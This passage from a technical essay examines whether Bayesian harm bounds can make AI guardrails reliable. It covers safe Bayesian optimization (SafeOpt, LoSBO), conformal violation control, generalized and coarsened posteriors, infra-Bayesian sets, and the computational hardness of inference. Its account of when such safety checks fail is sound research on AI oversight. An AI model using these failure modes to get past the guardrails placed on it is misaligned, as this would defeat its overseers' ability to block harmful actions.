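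A wrong kernel can also cause violations, even if the engineer uses the right number for the norm, because the norm of a function depends on the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues observed violations when the assumed length scale was four times too long. However, their figures for this case are inconsistent, because the violation rate they report for the worst function (9.43%) is lower than the rate across all runs (12.57%).

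*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on a simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. Kernels from the popular radial basis function family explained about 91% of the variance, but their intervals contained the true value only about 34% of the time. A rougher kernel, the Matérn-5/2, predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained the true value 74.5% of the time. Choosing the kernel with the smallest prediction error can therefore make the safety limits less reliable.

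*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that if its kernel is not expressive enough, its safety guarantee applies to the best approximation of the true dynamics that the kernel allows, rather than to the real system. This approximation is analogous to the closest hypothesis in a misspecified class.

### Why engineers can't supply the norm

Engineers often know how fast a quantity can change or how large it can get, but neither fact determines the norm. For example, suppose f is 1 at one setting and −1 at another. The norm of f must be at least 1.4 if the kernel value between the two settings is 0, and at least 14 if the kernel value is 0.99. Safety requires an upper bound on the norm, but these measurements give only a lower bound, because f could also have a narrow spike between them.

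Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm. Some define it through optimization problems over finite sets of settings, but these need exact function values and in practice give only lower bounds. For certain kernels, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, with more weight on high frequencies. This helps explain what the norm measures, but the researchers found no realistic case of anyone using such an expression to turn engineering knowledge into a number.

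Choosing a very large B is not a solution either. In the simulations, doubling the correct value left SafeOpt stuck at the start in 68% of runs. Engineers also cannot tell which values are large without some idea of the true norm. They cannot find B by trial and error, because the trials themselves would have to be safe.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) present the same experiments to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on this norm.

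### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It assumes a *Lipschitz bound* L, which limits how steeply f can change, and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at a setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and f can fall by at most L times the distance between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least h. With a measurement of 3, an error of at most 0.3, a threshold of 0 and a slope of at most 10 per unit, LoSBO certifies every setting within 0.27 units of x. In the earlier example, SafeOpt with the correct norm had a lower limit of 1.6 at the tested setting, so it could certify only settings within 0.16 units.

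LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next. A bad model can slow the search but can't make it unsafe, so engineers can tune β for performance. With β = 2, LoSBO reached 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the correct norm.

The theorem already ruled out violations in these experiments, because the experimenters computed L from the true function, added 10%, and knew the noise limit. The absence of violations in the table is therefore not independent evidence of safety. The experimenters did not test a value of L that was too low. If the true slope in the example could reach 20 per unit, performance 0.27 units away could be as low as −2.7, well below the threshold.

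Slope limits are familiar to engineers, who can sometimes derive them from physics or detailed simulations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, mentions that the Lipschitz method has been applied to car steering controllers. LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, and its developers suspect that it fails to do so in some unusual cases.

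### Controlling the rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the safety function, and in exchange allows a chosen fraction of the tests to be unsafe. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's intervals according to how often they have failed so far.

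Their algorithm keeps a running score that rises after a violation and falls after a safe test, and a higher score means a larger β. Suppose the engineer allows violations in 30% of 50 tests. With the settings from one of their experiments and a starting score of 0, each violation adds 1.45 and each safe test subtracts 0.55. A score of 1 or more makes β infinite, so after one violation the algorithm tests a setting from the initial safe set. That safe test lowers the score to 0.90, which gives a β of 1.6, and another safe test reduces β to 0.45.

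Because of this retreat, there can't be more than 15 violations in 50 tests, even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong. If the safety measurements are noisy, the algorithm counts a test as a violation unless the reading clears the threshold by a margin. The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability, and it requires a limit on how often large measurement errors occur.

In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues used a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate, which should have been zero, was above 30% for much of the run. The conformal version stayed within its 30% violation limit and found a setting with 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. When the kernel and norm bound were correct, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83%, compared with 84.5% for the conformal version with a 10% limit.

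The method needs to know after each test whether a violation occurred. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider cases where nobody can observe this directly. For example, a new drug might count as safe if the patient does no worse than on the standard treatment, but nobody can observe how a patient given the new drug would have done on the standard one. They estimate that outcome from past patients, using an interval with a known failure rate, and tighten the violation limit to compensate. This brings back an assumption about the data, that past patients resemble new ones or that reweighting can correct for the differences.

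### Estimated norms and certified errors

Other researchers have tried to keep SafeOpt but estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) introduced this approach with a weaker guarantee. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and set the bound B near the top of the range of their norms. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. Their algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

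The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to placing a prior on the function. Their 200 test functions were also random combinations of kernel functions, so the test was favorable. With their settings, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 89%, and that guarantee itself has a 1% chance of being wrong.

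Two later papers relax other assumptions. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, allow noise with frequent extreme values but still assume a known norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, drop that assumption and use the highest and lowest values of many sampled functions as the band. This works even for functions with sudden jumps, but the true function must come from the same distribution as the samples. They also note that existing estimates of norms and Lipschitz constants are either heuristic or lack a worst-case guarantee, so LoSBO's slope limit can't simply come from data either.

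A further option is to accept that the model is wrong and put a limit on the error. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, study optimization programs written by language models. One of their theorems assumes that the true function differs from some function in the model's space by at most ρ at every point. For n measurements with noise variance ν, the band becomes

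μ(x) ± [(β + ρ√(n/ν)) × σ(x) + ρ]

If ρ is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra term adds 1 to β after 100 measurements and 10 after 10,000. When the engineer measures the same setting repeatedly, σ shrinks at the same rate as this term grows, so the band always extends at least about 0.02, or 2ρ, on either side of the mean, however much data they collect. The theorem also needs valid limits on both the norm and ρ, which Yu and colleagues state their system does not guarantee.

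### Lessons for AI guardrails

The SafeOpt experiments show that an exact posterior doesn't protect a system whose safety limit depends on an unknown number. A guardrail based on the plausible set has the same weakness, because the right α depends on the unknown prior weight of the true hypothesis. In both cases, a cautious choice can prevent the system from doing anything useful. The developers of SafeOpt-type software responded by substituting convenient constants, and developers of a guardrail that blocks too much would face similar pressure to raise α.

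These violation rates don't carry over to a guardrail for a general AI system, because they come from artificial functions of one variable and runs of about 20 steps. SafeOpt also has advantages that such a guardrail would often lack. It measures the safety margin as a number, so it can learn from near misses, whereas a record of only whether harm occurred gives no warning before the first harm. The function it learns also stays the same during the run, while an AI system's surroundings change and may include people trying to deceive it.

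LoSBO's separation of safety from prediction could be useful more widely. A learned model could rank actions while a simpler rule, with assumptions that people can check, decides which ones to allow. But LoSBO's rule requires a measure of distance under which similar actions carry similar risks. Such a measure is plausible for a pump's speed but not for computer commands, where changing one character can delete a whole disk instead of a temporary folder.

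Conformal control could suit frequent, minor harms that people notice quickly, such as a poor recommendation, if the system has a safe action to fall back on. It is unsuitable for catastrophes because it becomes more cautious only after a violation. Even a limit of one violation per 100,000 actions would allow ten over a million actions.

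## Repairs for a wrong hypothesis class

LoSBO and conformal control remove the posterior from the safety decision. Other repairs keep the posterior but change how a system computes it or which hypotheses it covers. For a guardrail, the repair must ensure that the highest harm probability under any hypothesis in the plausible set is again at least as high as the true harm probability.

### Lower learning rates

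The most studied repair weakens the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*:

P_η(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. For the pump after five runs, η = 0.5 gives a weight of 34% to the sound pump, 42% to the worn bearing and 24% to the cracked shaft, compared with 21%, 53% and 26% under Bayes' rule.

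Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. In their experiments, it tried 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the observations in order, computes the generalized posterior from the earlier ones, and averages the hypotheses' log-loss on the next observation over that posterior. A hypothesis's log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the observation. SafeBayes picks the η with the smallest sum of these averages.

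The usual Bayesian criterion instead takes the logarithm of the average prediction and tends to pick a rate near 1. The difference matters when bad hypotheses form a good mixture. In the simplified regression example, the usual criterion rewards the mixture for scoring 0.25 above the best hypothesis, while SafeBayes penalizes it because its typical member scored 0.90 below that hypothesis.

In the regression experiments where Bayes' rule failed, SafeBayes quickly found the right model, and increasing the number of inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected it. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment, which is reasonable because half of them were uninformative easy points. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than Bayes' rule.

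An earlier theorem by Grünwald shows that SafeBayes converges to the closest hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight near it and no two hypotheses' probabilities for an observation differ by more than some fixed factor. The theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed so far, which Grünwald and van Ommen call awkward. They left open whether real data cause the problems SafeBayes is meant to fix. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) offers some evidence that they do, at least for networks, because a version of SafeBayes chose a learning rate below 1 on every real network tested.

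A lower rate can also correct the width of credible sets. If a model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, a rate of 1/4 gives the interval for the mean the correct coverage. In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) tested four ways of choosing the rate from data. All four worked when the misspecification was mild. When it was severe, SafeBayes chose rates that were too high, and its intervals were too narrow. The most reliable method, generalized posterior calibration, resamples the data many times and adjusts the rate until about 95% of the credible sets contain the original estimate. This method has no proof of validity. All four methods failed in a logistic regression example with severe misspecification. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), which proposes another method, concludes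 from this comparison that no single method resolves severe misspecification in all cases.

Even the right rate doesn't change the hypotheses. In the pressure example, every hypothesis still assumes a variance of 1, so the predicted chance of a burst is still 0.13% when the true chance is 6.7%. A lower rate also doesn't change which hypothesis fits best. If the pump has a loose coupling, a rate of 0.5 keeps the cracked shaft in the plausible set for about 71 runs on average instead of 36, and a rate of 0.1 keeps it there for about 355. Once the cracked shaft drops out, the harm bound falls to 1% as before.

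### The central condition

A suitable learning rate can restore the floor on the weight of the closest hypothesis, h*. Let W be the inverse of its generalized posterior weight:

(1) W = Σ [P(h) / P(h*)] × [P(D | h) / P(D | h*)]^η

A new independent observation z multiplies each term by another likelihood ratio, so the expected value after the observation is

(2) E[W′] = Σ [P(h) / P(h*)] × [P(D | h) / P(D | h*)]^η × E[(P(z | h) / P(z | h*))^η]

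The expectation at the end of line 2 is over the true process. If it is at most 1 for every h in the class, then E[W′] ≤ W, so W is a supermartingale that starts at 1/P(h*). Ville's inequality then applies as it did for the truth, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of h* never falls below δ × P(h*).

van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, call this requirement the *central condition*. It holds at η = 1 if the class contains the truth or is convex, and for other classes it often holds at some other rate. The table shows the expected ratio in three cases.

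| True process | Closest hypothesis | Rival | η = 1 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | Worn bearing | Cracked shaft | 1 | 0.953 | 0.983 |
| Loose coupling | Worn bearing | Cracked shaft | 1.071 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Fair coin | 60% coin | 40% coin | 1.083 | 1.021 | 1.001 |

With the loose coupling, Bayes' rule violates the condition, but any rate up to about 0.64 satisfies it. The other rival, the sound pump, causes no violation at any of these rates.

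The two wrong coins violate it at every positive rate. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 or 1/1.5 with equal probability, so the expectation is

(1.5^η + 1.5^(−η)) / 2 = cosh(η ln 1.5)

A hyperbolic cosine is above 1 except at zero, where the system learns nothing. Lowering the rate η to 0.1 makes the posterior's swings take about 100 times as many flips, but each hypothesis still eventually leaves the plausible set. The same thing happens whenever hypotheses that make different predictions are exactly tied. A near tie requires a very low rate: if the coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, η must be below about 0.01.

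*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) proves that the generalized posterior concentrates near the closest hypothesis when the central condition holds and the prior puts enough weight near that hypothesis. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) verifies the condition for a common family of regression models with the wrong noise distribution, provided extreme values are exponentially rare. It also notes that the condition is not guaranteed in general. Engineers can't check the condition directly, because the expectation depends on the true process. An estimate from data could miss a rare observation that is far more probable under some rival than under h*. When data depend on the past, the condition would have to hold with the same h* after every history, but a system's own actions can change which hypothesis is closest.

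Even if all this works, the harm bound covers only the harm that h* predicts. With the loose coupling and a rate of 0.5, there is a 95% probability that the worn bearing's weight never falls below 0.015. This guarantees only that the harm bound is at least 1%, while the true risk is 50%.

### Scoring hypotheses by a different loss

The learning rate scales the log-loss, but a posterior can also use a different loss, with weights proportional to P(h) × exp(−η × loss). Jewson reviews many options. Several limit the penalty for a surprising observation, so that a single faulty sensor reading can't determine which of two hypotheses is favored. Many still find the true hypothesis in a realizable problem, though they need more data. In a misspecified problem, they favor different hypotheses from those closest to the truth in KL divergence. The resulting weights are not guaranteed to be meaningful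 measures of uncertainty, because doubling a loss makes the posterior more concentrated without changing which hypothesis is best.

Limiting the penalty for surprises is risky when harm is a rare surprise. In the earlier example of a routine activity that causes harm once in 1,000 observations, the cautious hypothesis lost 0.010 per observation on the routine event under log-loss and regained 0.006 by predicting harm correctly. If the loss is instead the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, the cautious hypothesis loses 0.0049 on the routine event and regains only 0.000001 on harm.

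A loss aimed at the quantity of interest can do much better. Wu and Martin's logistic example estimated the smallest improvement in a medical measurement at which patients report feeling better. The likelihood-based posteriors estimated this threshold through a wrong model of the patients' answers. Wu and Martin then used a loss that counts the patients on the wrong side of a proposed threshold, which requires no model of the answers. Combined with generalized posterior calibration, this loss gave the intended 95% coverage at every sample size tested.

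A guardrail could similarly score hypotheses only on how well they predict harm. The cautious hypothesis would then score best if the data included enough correctly labeled harmful events. But there are no such events for an action that nobody has tried.

### Coarsened posteriors

Bayes' rule conditions on the exact data, although nobody expects the model to be exactly right. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) describes Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior, which instead conditions on model data falling within some distance of the observed data. If the distance is KL divergence, the result is approximately a generalized posterior. In Miller and Dunson's standard version, its learning rate is *a*/(*a* + *n*) for *n* observations and a chosen constant *a*, so the data never count for more than *a* observations.

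This cap can keep a slightly wrong hypothesis in the plausible set indefinitely. The cautious hypothesis about the untried action loses 0.01 nats per observation and drops out after losing 7.6 nats. With a = 500, its total loss approaches 5 nats, so it would usually stay in the set however much data arrived. The harm bound would then stay at 20%.

The same tolerance also keeps hypotheses that are wrong in the other direction. With a = 500, any hypothesis that starts with an equal weight and fits within about 0.015 nats per observation of the best one can stay forever. If an activity causes harm once in 1,000 times, a hypothesis that overestimates this risk tenfold loses only 0.007 nats per observation, so it can stay. The engineers must choose a without knowing how wrong their hypotheses are. In the loose coupling example, a would have to be below about 35 to keep the cracked shaft hypothesis,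 and even then the harm bound would be 20% instead of 50%.

Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, found coarsening robust in many experiments but report that it has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. Coarsening also reduces predictive power, and choosing the tolerance can require dozens of runs of a computationally demanding sampling algorithm.

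### Posteriors aimed at prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a description of Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. The standard posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

Σ q(h) × loss(h) + KL(q ‖ prior) / n

Here the loss is the average log-loss on n observations. As n grows, the second term vanishes, and the best choice is to put all the weight on the closest hypothesis. The predictively oriented posterior instead minimizes the loss of the combined prediction:

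loss(Σ q(h) × h) + KL(q ‖ prior) / n

The two posteriors behave similarly when the class contains the truth. Otherwise, the new posterior generally stays spread over several hypotheses, weighted to give the best mixture. For the two wrong coins, it settles near equal weights, and its prediction approaches that of a fair coin. If the two hypotheses gave harm probabilities of 20% and 0.1%, both would stay in the plausible set, and the harm bound would no longer depend on how the flips happened to fall.

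A mixture can keep a slightly wrong hypothesis for a long time, because a small weight on it barely affects the combined prediction. In the main theorems, n observations have roughly the influence of √n. With that discount, the cautious hypothesis about the untried action would still have about 11% of the weight after a million observations, compared with about 0.005% in a standard posterior with the same discount.

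McLatchie and colleagues prove that when some mixture of the hypotheses equals the true process, the predicted probability of a fixed event converges to its true probability. This guarantee does not require realizability, but it applies to the average prediction of the mixture. A guardrail that took the highest harm probability in the plausible set would rely on individual hypotheses, each of which could be badly wrong. If no mixture equals the true process, the average prediction is generally not calibrated.

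The guarantee is also weak for rare events. The bound on the mixture's divergence from the truth shrinks at a rate of about ln(n)/√n, which is 0.014 after a million observations. Ignoring a harm that happens one time in 1,000 adds only 0.006 to the divergence, so even if the bound were exactly 0.014, it would not rule out a mixture that ignored the harm. These posteriors also have no equivalent of the floor, because the supermartingale argument needs a simple rule for updating on one more observation, and they don't have one.

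Recent work has made the method more practical. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an accurate approximation whose density a computer can evaluate at any point, and *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) applies the idea to systems that change over time. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the method to test the model, which is probably wrong if the predictively oriented posterior stays spread out where the standard one concentrates. Such a test could warn a guardrail's operators about errors that affect the data, but it would miss a hypothesis class that is wrong only about untried actions.

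### A class that contains every program

None of these repairs adds the loose coupling to the engineers' list. The direct remedy is a hypothesis class so wide that it must include the truth. Bengio and colleagues rely on a class this wide in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI. Their Requirement 3.11 is that at least one causal model in the class is correct. They suggest a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a model's description.

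As calculated earlier, a 95% guarantee with such a prior requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³² if the true hypothesis is 100 bits long. The amount of data needed is moderate. A rival drops out of the plausible set when it falls about 72 nats behind the leading hypothesis, which takes 7,200 observations at 0.01 nats each, and every additional bit in the true hypothesis adds 0.69 nats. Computation is a much bigger problem, because the plausible set could have up to 2.5 × 10³¹ members.

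The wide class also makes the guardrail more cautious. Take the true program and add a clause stating that some untried action causes a disaster. If the clause is c bits long, the new program has 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the true one, and the data never change this ratio because the two agree about everything observed. If the true program is L bits long and leads the posterior, the altered program stays in the set when

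2⁻ᶜ ≥ 0.05 × 2⁻ᴸ, or c ≤ L + 4.3

A guardrail that allows for a truth 100 bits long must therefore consider every such clause of up to 104 bits, about 13 characters of text. A complete account of the real world would be far longer, and a guardrail that allowed for it would have to consider almost any disaster that someone could describe. Evidence about similar actions doesn't help, because the clause can apply to the new action alone.

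### Reasoners inside the world they model

A second objection to the wide class is that an AI system is part of the world it reasons about. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so we should not expect any class the agent can feasibly use to contain a complete description of the world.

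No program can compute the exact posterior over all programs, since that would require knowing which of them ever produce an output. An unlimited reasoner that had this posterior would therefore not be a program, and a world that included it might not match any hypothesis in the class. A real AI system, by contrast, is computable, so a program that describes its world may exist. But if the system ran that program in full to get predictions, it would have to simulate itself running the same simulation, and it could not finish in time to use the result.

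People and institutions respond to what they expect an AI system to do, so the outcome of an action can depend on the system's whole policy. A hypothesis that predicts outcomes from actions alone can't represent this dependence.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the world is harder to model when the predictor is part of it. They give each bit of every deployed prediction its own variable and exclude causal models in which those predictions influence the training data. Hypotheses can then describe the effects of a prediction without a circular definition. This solves a representation problem, but the predictor still can't compute with a complete model of its world.

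The objection is weaker against approximate models, because a hypothesis can treat the details of the computer as random noise and still predict a pump very well. But the floor requires exact probabilities, and in the earlier examples an error of 0.01 nats per observation was enough to remove a hypothesis that is right about harm.

### Sets of distributions

Another approach lets a hypothesis leave some probabilities unspecified. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define a hypothesis as a rule that assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken. The distribution may change each time, even in response to the agent's earlier behavior. In one of their examples, a household robot uses ordinary probabilities for its own movements and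 sets of distributions for people's behavior.

For the pump, one such hypothesis might be that the sensor trips on 30% to 40% of runs and that full speed bursts the pump with a probability between 1% and 60%. The loose coupling, with a trip rate of 35% and a burst probability of 50%, satisfies this hypothesis even though nobody thought of it. The highest harm probability in the set is 60%, which is a valid upper bound on the true 50%.

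Appel and Kosoy prove a guarantee about rewards. An action's value under a hypothesis is its worst expected reward over the set, and the highest such value for any action is the *maximin* value. An agent's *regret* is how far its total reward falls short of earning the maximin value on every round. For two kinds of problem, they give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Its average reward therefore eventually comes close to or exceeds the highest maximin value of any true hypothesis.

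This is much weaker than realizability in the usual sense, but it does not bound the harm from each action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of √T over a million rounds would allow about 1,000 rounds with the worst possible outcome. That may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but not for one whose mistakes could be catastrophic.

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a broader theory of such sets. It separates ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over, from *Knightian* uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. Each element of a set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Under that element, a plan with reward f has the value λ × E[f] + b. The agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value over the set.

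The offset is needed for updating. Suppose that under one distribution the sensor trips with probability 0.3, and that the agent's plan would earn 10 if the sensor did not trip. When the sensor trips, ordinary conditioning discards the branch where it did not. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a scale of 0.3 and adds an offset of 0.7 × 10 = 7, then rescales the result. Without the offset, an observation could change the worst case and make the agent abandon a plan that was best when chosen. Without Knightian uncertainty, there is only one distribution and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

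Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the situation doesn't change between decisions. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learning agents. It also chose the more profitable option in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. These tests show that an agent can carry out the updates, but not that the method would work with hypotheses about the wider world.

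A guardrail based on the plausible set already uses the worst case over several hypotheses. Replacing each hypothesis with a set would protect it against errors within the set, but would also make it permanently cautious. If a set allows burst probabilities of up to 60%, low-speed data can never reduce that figure. Someone also has to choose the limits. A range that ends at 40% would exclude the loose coupling, while a range from 0 to 100% would always be valid but would block every action.

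The computational problem also remains, because Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm can achieve similar regret in reasonable time for the reinforcement learning problems they study.

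## How hard exact inference is, and what error the harm bound tolerates

The harm bound assumes that the model class contains the truth and that the system computes the posterior over that class. Computing the posterior is hardest for broad classes, which are the most likely to contain the truth.

### What a guardrail has to compute

Computing the posterior requires the normalizing constant P(D), which is usually a sum over an enormous number of combinations of unknowns. The guardrail must also compute the probability of harm from the proposed action under each hypothesis, by summing over the action's possible outcomes. Then it must search the plausible set for the hypothesis with the highest probability of harm.

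P(D) cancels when the system compares a hypothesis's weight with the weights of those ranked above it, so the search doesn't need it. The search still has to find the plausible hypotheses that predict harm. The system can block an action once it finds one, but if it finds none, the action may still be dangerous because the search may have missed one.

Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest looking for a cautious hypothesis by sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature, a standard optimization method that increasingly favors high-scoring candidates. This often works well, but when the search finds nothing, we can't tell whether it missed a cautious hypothesis or there was none to find.

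### Worst cases in belief networks

The classic results concern *belief networks*, also called Bayesian networks. A belief network gives each variable a table of probabilities that depends on a few other variables, as wet grass depends on rain and sprinklers. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that was efficient on every network, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would also give efficient algorithms for a large family of logical and combinatorial problems. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithms for those problems exist (P ≠ NP).

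Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a belief network can encode a logical formula. Course notes from the University of Illinois use this example:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

Each variable becomes a node, each bracket becomes a node that is true if at least one of its parts is true, and a final node is true if all the brackets are. If fair coin tosses set the four variables, the final node is true with probability 11/16, because 11 of the 16 possible settings satisfy the formula. Computing this probability exactly amounts to counting the solutions. With 300 variables, even checking whether the probability is above zero means checking whether the formula has any solution.

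Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, considered restricted kinds of formula, including some for which a computer can find a solution in time proportional to the formula's length. For most of these, even estimating the number of solutions is intractable.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in belief networks is also NP-hard, whether the allowed error is absolute (such as "within 10 percentage points") or relative (such as "within a factor of two"). The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* notes that the absolute version holds for any error below 0.5, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

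A small example shows why such a rough estimate can be hard. Suppose fair coin tosses set the variables of a logical formula, a switch and ten spare variables. An alarm sounds if the switch is on and the formula is true, or if the switch is off and every other variable is true. Harm follows exactly when the switch is on. If the alarm has sounded and the formula has no solution, the switch must be off, so the probability of harm is zero. If the formula has even one solution, at least 1,024 of the equally likely settings that sound the alarm have the switch on and only one has it off, so the probability of harm is above 99.9%. A guardrail that could always estimate this probability to within 49 percentage points could therefore determine, for any formula, whether it has a solution.

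*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that inference cannot be solved efficiently even under several weaker goals that practitioners had hoped would be easier.

An important exception is networks without extreme probabilities, for which Dagum and Luby (1997) gave an efficient algorithm in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. Huggins explains that the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's table gives to the same value must not be too large. Logical formulas need tables with probabilities at or near 0 and 1, so these networks can't encode them. Huggins concludes that determinism makes efficient inference difficult.

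This exception is more useful to a guardrail that averages over hypotheses than to one that searches for the worst. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi show in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating the most probable joint setting of the variables, known as the MAP explanation, remains NP-hard even without extreme probabilities. Kwisthout argues in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that approximating it is intractable in general under each of four meanings of "approximate", such as nearly as probable as the best explanation or similar to it in structure. Finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis is a different problem from finding the most probable explanation, but it also requires maximizing over a huge set of combinations.

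Hypotheses written as programs or text raise the same difficulty. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyzes samplers that build a text piece by piece, guided by estimates of how promising each partial text is. If those estimates are inaccurate, sampling time can grow exponentially with the text's length. In the hardest cases, with B options at each of T steps, a sampler that tries Q candidates succeeds with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). With two options and 150 steps, this bound is Q/2¹⁰⁰, so a sampler that tries a trillion candidates would almost certainly fail.

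### Sampling from the posterior

A system can draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior weights without computing those weights. The standard tool is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk over hypotheses. At each step, the algorithm proposes a change to the current hypothesis and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the new hypothesis's weight to the current one's, so P(D) cancels. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each hypothesis equals its posterior weight.

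Markov chain Monte Carlo can take a very long time to converge. Suppose two good explanations differ in many details, and every path of small changes between them goes through explanations with 10⁻¹⁵ times their weight. The chain then needs on the order of 10¹⁵ steps to cross between them. Until it does, its output looks like a posterior with only one good explanation. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations*, call these methods the gold standard of approximate inference, but point out that their guarantees typically hold only as the running time goes to infinity.

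Even exact samples from the posterior can miss a hypothesis with little weight. If the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.0005, a system needs about 9,200 independent samples for a 99% chance of drawing it at least once. At a weight of 4 × 10⁻³², the lower bound for a 100-bit hypothesis, it would need about 10³².

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, show that drawing from a posterior can be far harder than drawing from the prior. They study diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, as priors for tasks such as reconstructing a medical scan from incomplete measurements. Their proof uses a *one-way function* f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Modern cryptography depends on such functions existing.

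In the basic construction, the prior picks a random string s and outputs it with f(s), which is fast. But a posterior sample given only f(s) includes an s that produces it, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f. The full construction encodes f(s) in the fine detail of a continuous distribution that a moderate-sized neural network can represent. Conditioning is therefore hard even when the prior is easy to sample and represent.

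The simplest exact method is *rejection sampling*, which draws from the prior until a draw matches the measurements. If 100 yes-or-no measurements each match with probability one half, this takes about 10³⁰ draws. Gupta and colleagues prove that in general no method can do much better if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. They also discuss particle methods, which keep a population of candidates and become exact as the population goes to infinity. If one-way functions exist, some problems require a population that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

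Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on a physics model of interacting magnets. They show that no efficient general method exists when the measurements are much more informative in some directions than in others, even if the system can already sample from the prior. They conclude that a provable method must either restrict the measurements or exploit structure in the prior.

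### What the hardness results leave open

These theorems show that no efficient algorithm handles every problem in a class, but many individual problems are easy. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) reports that exact inference is tractable when each variable has few possible values and the network has low tree-width, meaning roughly that its connections resemble a tree. Researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

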